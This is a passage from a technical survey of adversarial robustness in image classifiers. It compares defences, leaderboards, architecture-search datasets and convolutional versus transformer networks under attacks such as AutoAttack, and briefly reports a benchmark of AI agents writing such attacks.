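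The study also repeated most of its tests on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The table gives accuracy under the strongest attack at 4/255. HiFiC is related to Hyperprior but produces more realistic images, and ELIC is another learned compressor.

| Compressor | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| CRDR, high realism | 34.5% | 28.3% |
| ELIC | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.3% | 14.4% |
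| HiFiC | 11.8% | 10.1% |
| JPEG | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| Hyperprior | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Every score is lower on the transformer, but the compressors rank in the same order, except for two that are nearly tied. Both classifiers had ordinary training, so nearly all the robustness came from the compressor. A ranking of training methods might carry over less well to another network family.

### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

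Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool, however sophisticated, can evaluate defences comprehensively, because for any given attack, someone can build a fragile defence that stops it. They add that AutoAttack does not apply directly to defences that detect and reject images. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on four of the same defences, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues had broken completely.

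Neither AutoAttack nor the hand-made attacks were stronger on every defence tested with both. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a network trained with the Max-Mahalanobis loss to 0.00%, while the hand-made attack reduced it to "under 0.5%". On ME-Net with adversarial training, AutoAttack's version for randomised defences reduced accuracy to 26.3%, compared with 32% for the hand-made attack, although the two teams may have tested different copies of the model.

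The argument also applies only to a fixed attack, not to a program that reads each defence's code and writes a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can write such attacks. The strongest combination of AI agents broke 87% of defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises but only 37% of defences in their original research code. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30% respectively. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched it on the exercises, with 75%, but broke only 13% of the defences in their original code.

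An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes the benchmark, which has 24 exercises and 51 real defence implementations chosen for variety. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images and has to return altered images within the budget. In that version, the best agent on real code was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13 and completed a successful attack on 11.

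Most failures thus came before the attack itself, while the agents were trying to get research code to run and make it differentiable. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. These failures came more from programming problems than from misunderstanding the defences. The published results date from mid-2025, and AI agents have become much better at programming since, so 37% is probably well below what current agents could do.

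The benchmark also counts an attack as successful if it brings accuracy below half of the accuracy on unaltered pictures, which differs from what an evaluator needs. AutoAttack's result of 18.5% accuracy on k-winners-take-all would count as a success, even though a better attack brought accuracy below half of that. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.1% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 44.0% under AutoAttack, which is just above half, so an agent that measured its robustness correctly would count as having failed. Because the collection includes some adversarially trained networks, even a perfect attacker might not reach a 100% success rate.

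## What leaderboards and large sets of architectures show

Re-tests of published defences change the attack but mostly keep the original networks. Measuring how much robustness depends on the network requires scores for many architectures under the same attack. Leaderboards provide such scores for trained models from many papers. A few research teams have also attacked every architecture in a defined set, which removes differences in training but covers only similar networks.

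### Which networks RobustBench covers

In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 had 99 entries, including one undefended network for comparison. Of these, 94 are residual networks or systems built on them, and 75 of the 94 are or contain WideResNets. Two networks, WRN-28-10 and WRN-34-10, account for 43 entries. The five entries not based on residual networks are three XCiT transformers, whose attention compares features instead of patches, a DenseNet-121 and a plain five-layer convolutional network. The table has no VGG, so robustness results on VGG-16 have no direct counterpart there.

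The RobustBench table for CIFAR-100 is similar. The ImageNet counts below come from the downloadable models described in *RobustBench* by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, a slightly smaller set than the full leaderboard. ImageNet scores are not comparable with CIFAR scores because ImageNet uses a different budget, 4/255.

| Network family | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
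| Residual networks and their variants | 94 | 35 | 8 |
| Transformers | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| ConvNeXt | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| ConvNeXt and transformer together | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other convolutional networks | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 99 | 38 | 30 |
| Best residual network | 73.7% | 42.7% | 48.9% |
| Best transformer | 57.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% |

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with larger filters and other features borrowed from transformers. In the table, "residual networks" means only ResNets and their direct descendants, although ConvNeXts and transformers also have skip connections.

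The imbalance reflects where researchers have worked. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) observed in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that researchers had studied adversarial training extensively on ResNets and small images, but knew much less about it on ImageNet. The three tables also contain no entries from papers dated after 2024 and no state space models. *VanillaBench* (2026), which takes its robust models from the leaderboard, still counted 98 for CIFAR-10 and 38 for CIFAR-100 in July 2026.

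### Why the order changes between CIFAR and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, the top 21 entries are WideResNets or systems containing one, and the best transformer ranks 44th. On ImageNet, the best residual network ranks 17th, behind transformers, ConvNeXts and a combination of the two. Swin-L, a transformer that computes attention within small windows and shifts them from layer to layer, ranks first. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed the same leaders in June 2026, Swin-L for ImageNet and WRN-94-16 for CIFAR-10.

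The rankings of individual designs change in the same way between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. RaWideResNet, a WideResNet redesigned for robustness, ranks fourth on CIFAR-10 and 17th on ImageNet. The largest XCiT ranks 44th on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it ranks above every residual network except RaWideResNet.

The networks in these tables also differ in how they were trained, so the rankings don't establish that convolutions suit small images and attention suits large ones. Every model in the top 37 on CIFAR-10 used real or synthetic images beyond the standard training set, and the top ten all used at least 20 million synthetic ones. The best model without extra images is a WRN-34-20 at 58.1%, more than 15 points behind the leader. The WRN-70-16 architecture scores from 57.1% to 70.7%, depending on the training method and data. A PreActResNet-18, a much smaller network, reaches 58.5% with 100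 million synthetic images, which is higher than either WRN-70-16 trained without extra images.

The three XCiTs were also trained on extra data, but their entries list no synthetic images. Their low rank on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due more to their training than to attention.

Training matters at least as much on ImageNet. The smaller Swin-B appears four times in the collection, with these scores:

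| Paper | Swin-B robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|
| *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* | 56.2% |
| *MIMIR* | 55.9% |
| *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* | 51.6% |
| *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* | 38.3% |

Results for one architecture span 18 points, more than the 11 points between the best transformer and the best residual network. The first of those papers also trained ConvNeXts, and Swin-L leads ConvNeXt-L by only 1.1 points and Swin-B leads ConvNeXt-B by only 0.3. Five of the seven adversarially trained residual networks in the ImageNet collection date from 2019 or 2020, so the table largely compares older training methods on ResNets with newer ones on transformers and ConvNeXts.

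### Who enters, and which models the rules exclude

Designers usually run the standard evaluation on their own models and submit the results to the leaderboard, so they have little reason to submit a defence that does badly. The CIFAR-10 table fits this pattern. Its twelve defences with a robust accuracy below 40% all come from papers from 2019 or 2020. Many of these could be listed without a submission from their designers, because the leaderboard grew out of the AutoAttack tests, in which Croce and Hein chose which defences to attack. Better testing before publication may also partly explain why no later defences in the table fall below 40%.

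Leaderboards can also omit very strong models, so the best score on one is a poor guide to how robust a network family can be. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a large vision transformer, ViT-g, trained on the roughly one billion images of DataComp-1B. It beat the previous ImageNet record for ℓ∞ robustness by 11.4 points, but it is not on the leaderboard, where the top score is now 59.7%. If the previous record was close to that, ViT-g would have scored about 71%.

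The rules exclude other models on purpose. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept only defences that

1. have gradients that are generally not zero,
2. give the same output each time for the same picture, and
3. do not run an optimisation loop to classify it.

The leaderboard has these rules on the grounds that defences breaking them often hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness, except where a proof supports the claim. The restrictions make a fixed set of attacks more trustworthy, but they also mean the leaderboard offers no evidence about randomised ensembles or defences that search for a clean version of each picture before classifying it. AutoAttack can still give wrong scores for accepted models, as the corrected scores for three add-on components showed.

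### Measuring whether two rankings agree

Comparing thousands of architectures requires a single number for how well two rankings agree. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank and compares the ranks. With n networks and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where d is the difference between a network's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no overall relation.

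As an example, take the eight CIFAR-10 WideResNets whose published scores Croce and Hein checked with AutoAttack.

| Training method | Rank by published score | Rank under AutoAttack | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Unlabelled pictures | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature scattering | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Pre-training | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 6 | 7 | 1 |
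| TRADES | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 8 | 4 | 16 |

The last column adds up to 88, so ρ = 1 − 528/504, or about −0.05. For these eight methods, the published ranking was almost uncorrelated with the ranking under AutoAttack. For the four methods whose scores held up, ρ is 1. The eight are not a random sample, since half of them are notable failures.

### Every architecture in one set, after ordinary training

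Neural architecture search is the automated search for good network designs. To compare search methods, researchers often use NAS-Bench-201, a set of networks that Xuanyi Dong and Yi Yang published in 2020. Each network repeats a small block called a cell, which has four nodes joined by six edges. Each edge has one of five options: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection, or nothing. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, but many are equivalent, and only 6,466 are distinct.

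Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked all 6,466 architectures. They used 19,398 existing networks, one per architecture for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120 (a version of ImageNet with 120 classes and 16×16-pixel images), all trained in the ordinary way. They attacked each one with FGSM, 40 steps of PGD, 100 steps of Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries, at budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255.

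The team also ran local search, which starts from one architecture and keeps making small changes that improve a chosen score. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. The second column gives the best score any architecture reached under each attack, so the rows may refer to different networks. The last two columns are averages over 100 searches.

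| Attack | Best of all 6,466 | Search by clean accuracy | Search by FGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| FGSM | 69.2% | 64.0% | 69.1% |
| PGD | 58.9% | 41.2% | 48.3% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.0% | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Square Attack | 73.6% | 69.6% | 69.5% |

A search by FGSM accuracy found networks that were within 0.2 points of the best under FGSM but 31 points below the best under Auto-PGD. The networks from the two searches had nearly the same accuracy under Square Attack, although they differed by more than four points under Auto-PGD. After ordinary training, the best architecture thus depends heavily on the attack. Jung and colleagues likewise found that rankings agreed better between budgets of one attack than between different attacks.

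Gradient masking may explain some of this. Ordinary training can make a network so confident that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, as happened with the ballot readers, and Auto-PGD might work badly on the network that had 54.0% accuracy under it. Comparing the results of all four attacks on each picture would help settle this, but the dataset stores accuracies, confidences and confusion matrices, not the result for each picture.

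Architecture matters within the set. The 408 networks with exactly two 3×3 convolutions in each cell and no 1×1 convolutions all have the same number of weights, yet their average accuracy under attack ranged from 21% to 40%. The averages cover all the attacks and budgets, and most of the budgets are far below 8/255. Most of the best 20 networks put their convolutions one after the other instead of side by side.

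### The same architectures after adversarial training

Almost nobody would deploy an ordinarily trained network as a defence, so the ranking after adversarial training is more useful. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a dataset for this ranking, NAS-RobBench-201, in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*. They trained each of the 6,466 architectures on the same three datasets with three random seeds each, about 58,000 training runs in all. Every run used seven PGD steps at 8/255 and lasted 50 epochs. The training took about 107,000 GPU-hours, or less than two hours per run, which is possible only because the networks and images are so small.

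They then compared rankings on CIFAR-10 with each other and with those of Jung and colleagues. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each ranking with accuracy under PGD after adversarial training. All attacks use a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Ranking | Correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| FGSM accuracy, adversarial training | 0.998 |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 0.985 |
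| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy, ordinary training | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy, ordinary training | 0.382 |

The value in the last row is lower than the others. An architecture's clean accuracy after ordinary training predicts its robustness after adversarial training far better than its PGD accuracy does. Wu and colleagues take the low value to mean that an architecture chosen from the earlier dataset may not be robust after adversarial training.

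A simpler explanation is that PGD at 8/255 leaves ordinarily trained networks with almost no accuracy to rank. RobustBench's undefended WideResNet scores 0.0% at that budget. If most of the 6,466 networks are also near zero, small chance differences decide their order. A network with a true robust accuracy of 0.1% would classify about ten of the 10,000 test images correctly, and chance could easily add or remove three. Broken designs could even rank above working ones. If a cell passes no information on, the network gives every image the same label, so it scores 10% on CIFAR-10 with or without an attack.

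The other correlations support this explanation. PGD accuracy after ordinary training also correlates weakly with the same networks' clean accuracy (0.322) and FGSM accuracy (0.487). FGSM is a weaker attack that leaves more accuracy to compare, and the FGSM ranking after ordinary training correlates at 0.937 with the ranking after adversarial training. So the 0.382 correlation is weak evidence that adversarial training reorders architectures. A fairer test would rank the ordinarily trained networks under PGD at a smaller budget such as 1/255, where their scores still differ widely.

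### What a correlation of 0.998 leaves open

The highest figure also needs care, because FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient of the same loss. We can't infer from their agreement whether a gradient-free attack would rank the networks the same way. Wu and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They grouped the architectures by how many of the six edges carry nothing, took the most robust network from each group, and ran Square Attack and PGD at 3/255.

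| Empty edges | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2% | 69.3% |
| 1 | 68.7% | 68.8% |
| 2 | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| 3 | 64.7% | 64.8% |
| 4 | 45.3% | 44.3% |

Accuracy under the two attacks differed by at most 0.1 points on the first four networks, and both attacks gave the same ranking of all five. On the sparsest network, Square Attack lowered accuracy by one point more than PGD, so PGD must have missed some adversarial examples there. Accuracy fell to zero for all five networks at large budgets. These results are encouraging for adversarially trained convolutional networks, but they cover only five of the 6,466 networks.

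A correlation over the whole set also gives little information about the best networks, which are the ones people want to choose between. Shuffling the top m of n networks at random lowers a perfect correlation by about (m/n)³ on average. For the top 1,000 of 6,466, the drop is 0.004, so ρ would still be 0.996 even though the order of the best thousand was random. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the rankings by clean and robust accuracy, which matched well near the bottom and less well near the top.

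Within this set, guiding local search by clean accuracy instead of PGD accuracy made little difference. The most robust architecture had 48.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Local search found networks that averaged 48.1% when guided by PGD accuracy and 47.8% when guided by clean accuracy.

Size may explain much of the agreement. The ten most robust architectures use 3×3 convolutions on most edges, which gives them many weights. Jung and colleagues found that larger networks in the set were generally more robust after ordinary training as well. If larger networks do better under every attack, the rankings will agree even if the finer details of a design matter differently for each attack. Correlations among networks of equal size would be a harder test of the agreement.

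Both studies report similar results for the cell's fourth edge. The ten best adversarially trained designs usually have a skip connection there. Jung and colleagues number the edges so that the fourth joins the cell's input directly to its output. They found that a single convolution on that edge seemed to make networks more fragile, while a skip connection did no harm. If both teams use the same numbering, the best cells resemble the basic block of a ResNet, with convolutions on one path and a shortcut around them.

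### How far the rankings carry across datasets

Wu and colleagues report that network rankings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120 are highly correlated after adversarial training, and suggest searching for robust designs on a small dataset before moving to a larger one. Jung and colleagues had earlier found that, after ordinary training, the correlation between datasets was positive for FGSM but close to zero or even negative for the stronger attacks. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Networks scoring near zero could again explain the low correlations, at least at the larger budgets.

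For adversarially trained networks, then, the ranking of architectures on CIFAR-10 probably predicts their ranking on CIFAR-100 fairly well. The evidence for ImageNet is much weaker, because ImageNet16-120 images have 256 pixels, a quarter as many as CIFAR images, while standard ImageNet images have about 50,000.

The 6,466 networks also differ only in their cell. They share the same first layer, the same number of cells and the same way of connecting them, and the shared skeleton includes residual blocks whatever the cell contains. Wu and colleagues name the lack of vision transformers as a main limitation. Their dataset can show which convolutional cell to prefer, but it includes no transformers or state space models, and a high correlation within one family is no evidence of how different families rank.

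A more recent dataset, from *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025), covers 3,000 vision transformers sampled from three sets of designs called Autoformer-Tiny, Small and Base. It measures how well they perform on images that differ in kind from their training images. But every network is tested on the same images, and no attacker alters them to fool the network being tested, so the results cannot be used as a measure of robust accuracy under attack.

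No comparable dataset of adversarially trained transformers appears to exist, and the computation required is an obvious reason. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and they are much larger. If computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels, one pass through ImageNet takes more than 1,200 times as much computation as one pass through CIFAR-10, before allowing for the larger networks that ImageNet needs.

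## Controlled comparisons of convolutional networks, transformers and state space models

A leaderboard score reflects both a network's design and its training. Controlled comparisons try to separate the two effects by holding the training recipe constant. The recipe includes the optimiser (which turns gradients into weight updates), the learning rate, the augmentation (random changes to the training pictures), the number of epochs and the starting weights. Holding it constant is difficult because a recipe that works for one network family can fail on another.

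In a shared-recipe comparison, researchers train every network the same way, so no family gets an advantage from more careful training. But a recipe developed on ResNets may suit ResNets best. If another network is less robust, researchers can't tell from the comparison whether the cause is its design or a recipe that doesn't suit it.

In a tuned comparison, each family gets its own training recipe. This is closer to the choice a user faces, since users would also pick a recipe that suits their network. The bias now favors the family whose recipe was searched for longer. A tuned score is an upper bound on the trained network's robustness, since a better attack may lower it, and a lower bound on what the family can achieve, since a better recipe may raise it.

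### Early claims that transformers are more robust

Several papers in 2021 concluded that transformers resist attack better than convolutional networks. Their experiments used publicly available networks that had ordinary training. Such networks have almost no robustness at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, so differences appear only at much smaller budgets. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) tested 20 networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures each in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. They used each network as its designers had tuned it, arguing that a common setting could favour some networks. The table gives robust accuracy for six of the networks.

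| Network | PGD, ε = 0.001 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.001 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 55.4% | 48.1% | 6.0% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 41.9% | 34.5% | 3.8% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 42.4% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Swin-S | 40.0% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| VGG-16 | 26.3% | 16.7% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 24.9% | 14.3% | 0.4% |

A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of 1/255. At 0.01, no network kept more than 0.1% under AutoAttack.

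The plain transformer leads under both attacks, but the ranking of the other models depends on the attack. Swin-S, also a transformer, is 14 points above VGG-16 under PGD and 9 points below it under AutoAttack. Judged by PGD alone, Swin-S would be further evidence that transformers are more robust.

Extra training data doesn't explain the transformers' lead. ViT-S/16 was trained on 14 million additional images, but a ResNet-50 pre-trained on 940 million kept only 8.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at the smallest budget, while a transformer trained on ImageNet alone kept 42.7%. Shao and colleagues proposed that convolutional networks rely more on fine detail than transformers do. They ran PGD, split its changes into coarse and fine patterns, and applied each part separately. At a budget of 0.01, the fine part left ViT-S/16 with 40.4% accuracy and a ResNet-50 with 3.3%, while the coarse part left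 both near 60%. However, they got the coarse part by filtering a finished attack, and an attack that searched among coarse changes from the start would probably do more damage.

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) reached the same conclusion and included gradient-free attacks. One of these, the Boundary Attack, needed an ℓ2 change of 3.98 to fool ViT-B/16 and 1.74 to fool ResNet-50, which makes the transformer look more than twice as robust. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients, needed only 0.468 and 0.371, a ratio of about 1.3. The Boundary Attack therefore made much larger changes than necessary on both networks, especially on the transformer, so most of the apparent gap came from the attack. The transformer's lead also shrank quickly as the allowed change grew. At 0.3/255, PGD fooled ViT-B/16 on 64%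 of pictures and ResNet-50 on 86%, but at 1/255 it fooled them on 97.5% and 99.5%.

*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Deforges, 2021) also ranked transformers above convolutional networks in robustness, but found that adding attention blocks helped only against transfer attacks, not white-box ones.

### A tie after adversarial training

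Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that comparisons between the two families often use a small ResNet and a transformer more than three times its size, and train them differently. They compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about 22 million, and trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs. With ordinary training, both had 77% accuracy on clean images. Under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 0.001, the transformer had 22.1% accuracy and the ResNet 17.8%, a far smaller gap than between the public networks. With perturbations of up to 4/255, both had 0% accuracy.

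They then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255, using a single PGD step per update to save computation. The transformer's training collapsed, leaving it with about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack, because strong augmentation and adversarial changes together made the images too hard to learn from. Gradually strengthening the augmentation over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. The ResNet did much worse than the transformer until the team replaced its activation function. ResNets normally use ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, while transformers use GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape.

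| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

One component therefore accounted for the whole nine-point gap. The tie is also more trustworthy than most comparisons across families, because PGD overestimated the robustness of both GELU networks by about the same amount. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 4.8 points more than PGD on each.

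The training recipes were not identical, though. The ResNet kept momentum SGD, a standard optimiser for convolutional networks, with light augmentation, while the transformer used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, with heavy augmentation. When the team tried swapping recipes, the transformer lost 8.4 points under PGD with the ResNet's recipe, and the ResNet's training collapsed with AdamW. The experiment was therefore a partly tuned comparison of one pair of networks. It refutes the claim that attention is necessary for the higher score, but a better recipe for either network could still put that network ahead.

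### Why a larger study put transformers first

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) compared 49 ImageNet architectures and reported that transformers were the most robust, followed by MLP-Mixers and then convolutional networks. They used the same augmentation and training length throughout, but trained most convolutional networks with SGD, and transformers and mixers with AdamW because these fail to train with SGD.

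The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tang and colleagues ranked networks with ordinary training. Under ordinary training, Bai and colleagues found a small lead for the transformer at a budget of 0.001, and the tie appeared only after adversarial training. Networks with ordinary training are also hard to rank beyond tiny budgets. ViT-B/16, for example, scored 22.3% against the union of all attacks at their smallest budgets, 0.06% at the middle ones and zero at the largest.

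Even within this study, the ranking of models changed with the attack and the perturbation budget. ViT was more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under the single-step FGSM. Under PGD, DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet, at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% clean accuracy with the shared augmentation and 75.1% with a recipe designed for transformers. This higher clean accuracy did not bring higher robustness, as the model's score at the smallest budgets fell from 22.3% to 18.7%.

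### Twenty architectures with one recipe

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison of architectures adversarially trained with a shared recipe, in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*. They trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using AdamW, the same augmentation and 100 epochs for all of them. They then attacked each network under that budget and under two not used in training, an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 and an ℓ1 budget of 40, where ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The last column shows how many images each network still classified correctly under every attack.

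| Network | Main operation | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | attention | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| CoAtNet | both | 39.9% | 33.8% | 42.3% | 32.2% |
| ViT | attention | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| MLP-Mixer | neither | 31.8% | 29.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| VGG | convolution | 41.7% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 25.3% |
| Swin | attention | 41.3% | 26.6% | 30.5% | 25.0% |
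| WideResNet | convolution | 44.1% | 22.6% | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| ResNet | convolution | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| CvT | both | 33.7% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

The convolutional networks did best under the kind of attack used in their training, and most transformers did better under the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks overfit to the training attack. Across all 20 architectures, the Spearman correlation between the ranking under ℓ∞ AutoAttack and the ranking under all attacks is about −0.45. Choosing a network by its ℓ∞ score would therefore tend to give one of the worse ones against an attacker who can use any of the three limits.

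Changing the attack within the ℓ∞ limit mattered much less. Accuracy was 7 to 11 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD on every network, and this gap was about 1.5 points larger for the convolutional networks than for the rest. The convolutional networks' lead was therefore slightly larger under PGD, but the broad order of the networks was the same under both attacks.

ResNet is nearly four points ahead of VGG under ℓ∞ AutoAttack but 11 points behind it under all attacks, where VGG is level with Swin. A finding about robustness to unfamiliar limits may therefore not carry over even between the two designs that most robustness papers use.

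Patch size has a similarly large effect. Reducing PVTv2's patches from 4×4 pixels to a single pixel raised its score under ℓ∞ AutoAttack from 38.2% to 46.6%, above every convolutional network, but lowered its score under all attacks from 33.5% to 21.1%, close to WideResNet. Smaller patches make a transformer's processing more local, and its pattern of strengths then resembles that of a convolutional network.

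Liu and colleagues attribute the transformers' broader robustness to sparse weights, most of which are close to zero, and derive a bound on the error that is lower when the weights are sparse. Their own measurements only partly support this explanation. VGG's weights are slightly less sparse than ResNet's, yet its score under all attacks is much higher. Forcing a ResNet's weights to be sparser raised its score under all attacks by only about two points. Attention, which they credit with producing the sparsity, also seems to explain little of the gap. A CoAtNet with all its attention replaced by convolutions scored 27.6% under all attacks, compared with 30.3% for a version with attention in three of its four stages and 14.3% for ResNet.

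### Recipes designed for transformers

When networks are compared using a shared training recipe, all of them may fall well short of what better training could achieve. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) starts from such a case. The small transformer XCiT-S is more accurate than ResNet-50 on unperturbed ImageNet images, at 82.0% to 76.0%. But after adversarial training with the usual transformer recipe, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was only 28.7%, compared with 35.5% for the GELU ResNet-50 that Bai and colleagues had trained.

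The usual recipe for training vision transformers uses heavy augmentation, such as blending two pictures or pasting part of one into another, to make up for their lack of built-in assumptions about images. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 32 small models on 100 ImageNet classes to test each part of this recipe, including all 16 combinations of four heavy augmentations. Dropping all four raised robust accuracy by 3.8 points. The final recipe also increases the perturbation budget gradually at the start of training and uses stronger weight decay, which keeps the weights small. On the full ImageNet, it raised the robust accuracy of XCiT-S by 13.1 points, to about 42%.

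The transformer thus went from seven points behind the ResNet to six points ahead, with no change to either architecture. The team had searched for a better transformer recipe but taken the ResNet's score from earlier work, so the comparison is biased toward the transformer. Computation limits adversarial training on ImageNet to a few attack steps per update. The team's explanation is that these short attacks stayed more effective against the transformer trained with the light recipe, so it learned from harder examples.

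Singh and colleagues compared ConvNeXt and ViT in more detail and reached a different conclusion about augmentation. They changed the training recipe in stages and also replaced the stem, the first part of the network. A ViT's usual stem cuts the picture into separate patches of 16×16 pixels. Their replacement passes the picture through four small convolutions that gradually shrink it, and adds very few weights. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at 4/255, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

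| Training | ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | ViT-S, patch stem | ViT-S, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinarily trained network | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

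With the convolutional stem, ConvNeXt leads ViT by 3.2 points in the first row, trails it by 2.1 in the second, and leads by 3.5 and 1.4 in the last two. A comparison based only on the second row would therefore give the opposite ranking. ConvNeXt's lead in the last row is also smaller than the four points that ViT gains from a new stem.

Heavy augmentation helped ConvNeXt here because training began from a network that already classified ordinary pictures well. When training began from random weights with the same augmentation, ConvNeXt failed to train. The augmentation made almost no difference for ViT-S, so following the advice to leave it out does a transformer little harm.

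The stem matters even more under unfamiliar limits. With patch stems and the full recipe, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S score 38.0% and 37.5% at an ℓ2 budget of 2. With convolutional stems, they score 48.4% and 50.4%. Changing the stem shifts the score by at least ten points, while the two families differ by at most two. On ImageNet, then, a modern convolutional network shows little of the weakness to unfamiliar limits that ResNet showed on CIFAR-10.

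### How a transformer passed WideResNet on CIFAR-10

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack for a transformer on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Until then, WideResNets had seemed more robust than transformers on small images. The team, which is not the one that built NAS-RobBench-201, reasoned that transformers led on ImageNet because they had enough data there, and that synthetic images could provide enough for CIFAR.

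They closely followed an earlier team's recipe for WideResNets, which uses TRADES with ten attack steps and a mix of 80% synthetic and 20% real images. The synthetic images came from a set of 50 million generated by a diffusion model. The networks, ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2, split each image into 256 patches of 2×2 pixels. The team changed the optimiser to Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step and uses the gradients only to set the direction.

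| Network | Optimiser | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | SGD | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WRN-28-10 | Lion | 92.47% | 67.42% |
| ViT-B/2 | SGD | 75.06% | not reported |
| ViT-B/2 | Lion | 94.35% | 71.31% |

If both models had been trained with the same recipe, the transformer would have performed very poorly with SGD but better than the WideResNet with Lion. The WideResNet scored about the same with both optimisers, although it needed half the learning rate and twice the weight decay to train stably with Lion. Bai and colleagues attribute the transformer's poor result with SGD to uneven gradients in its attention layers, which an optimiser with adaptive steps evens out. The SGD run also used a learning rate chosen for WideResNets, so tuning might have improved the result.

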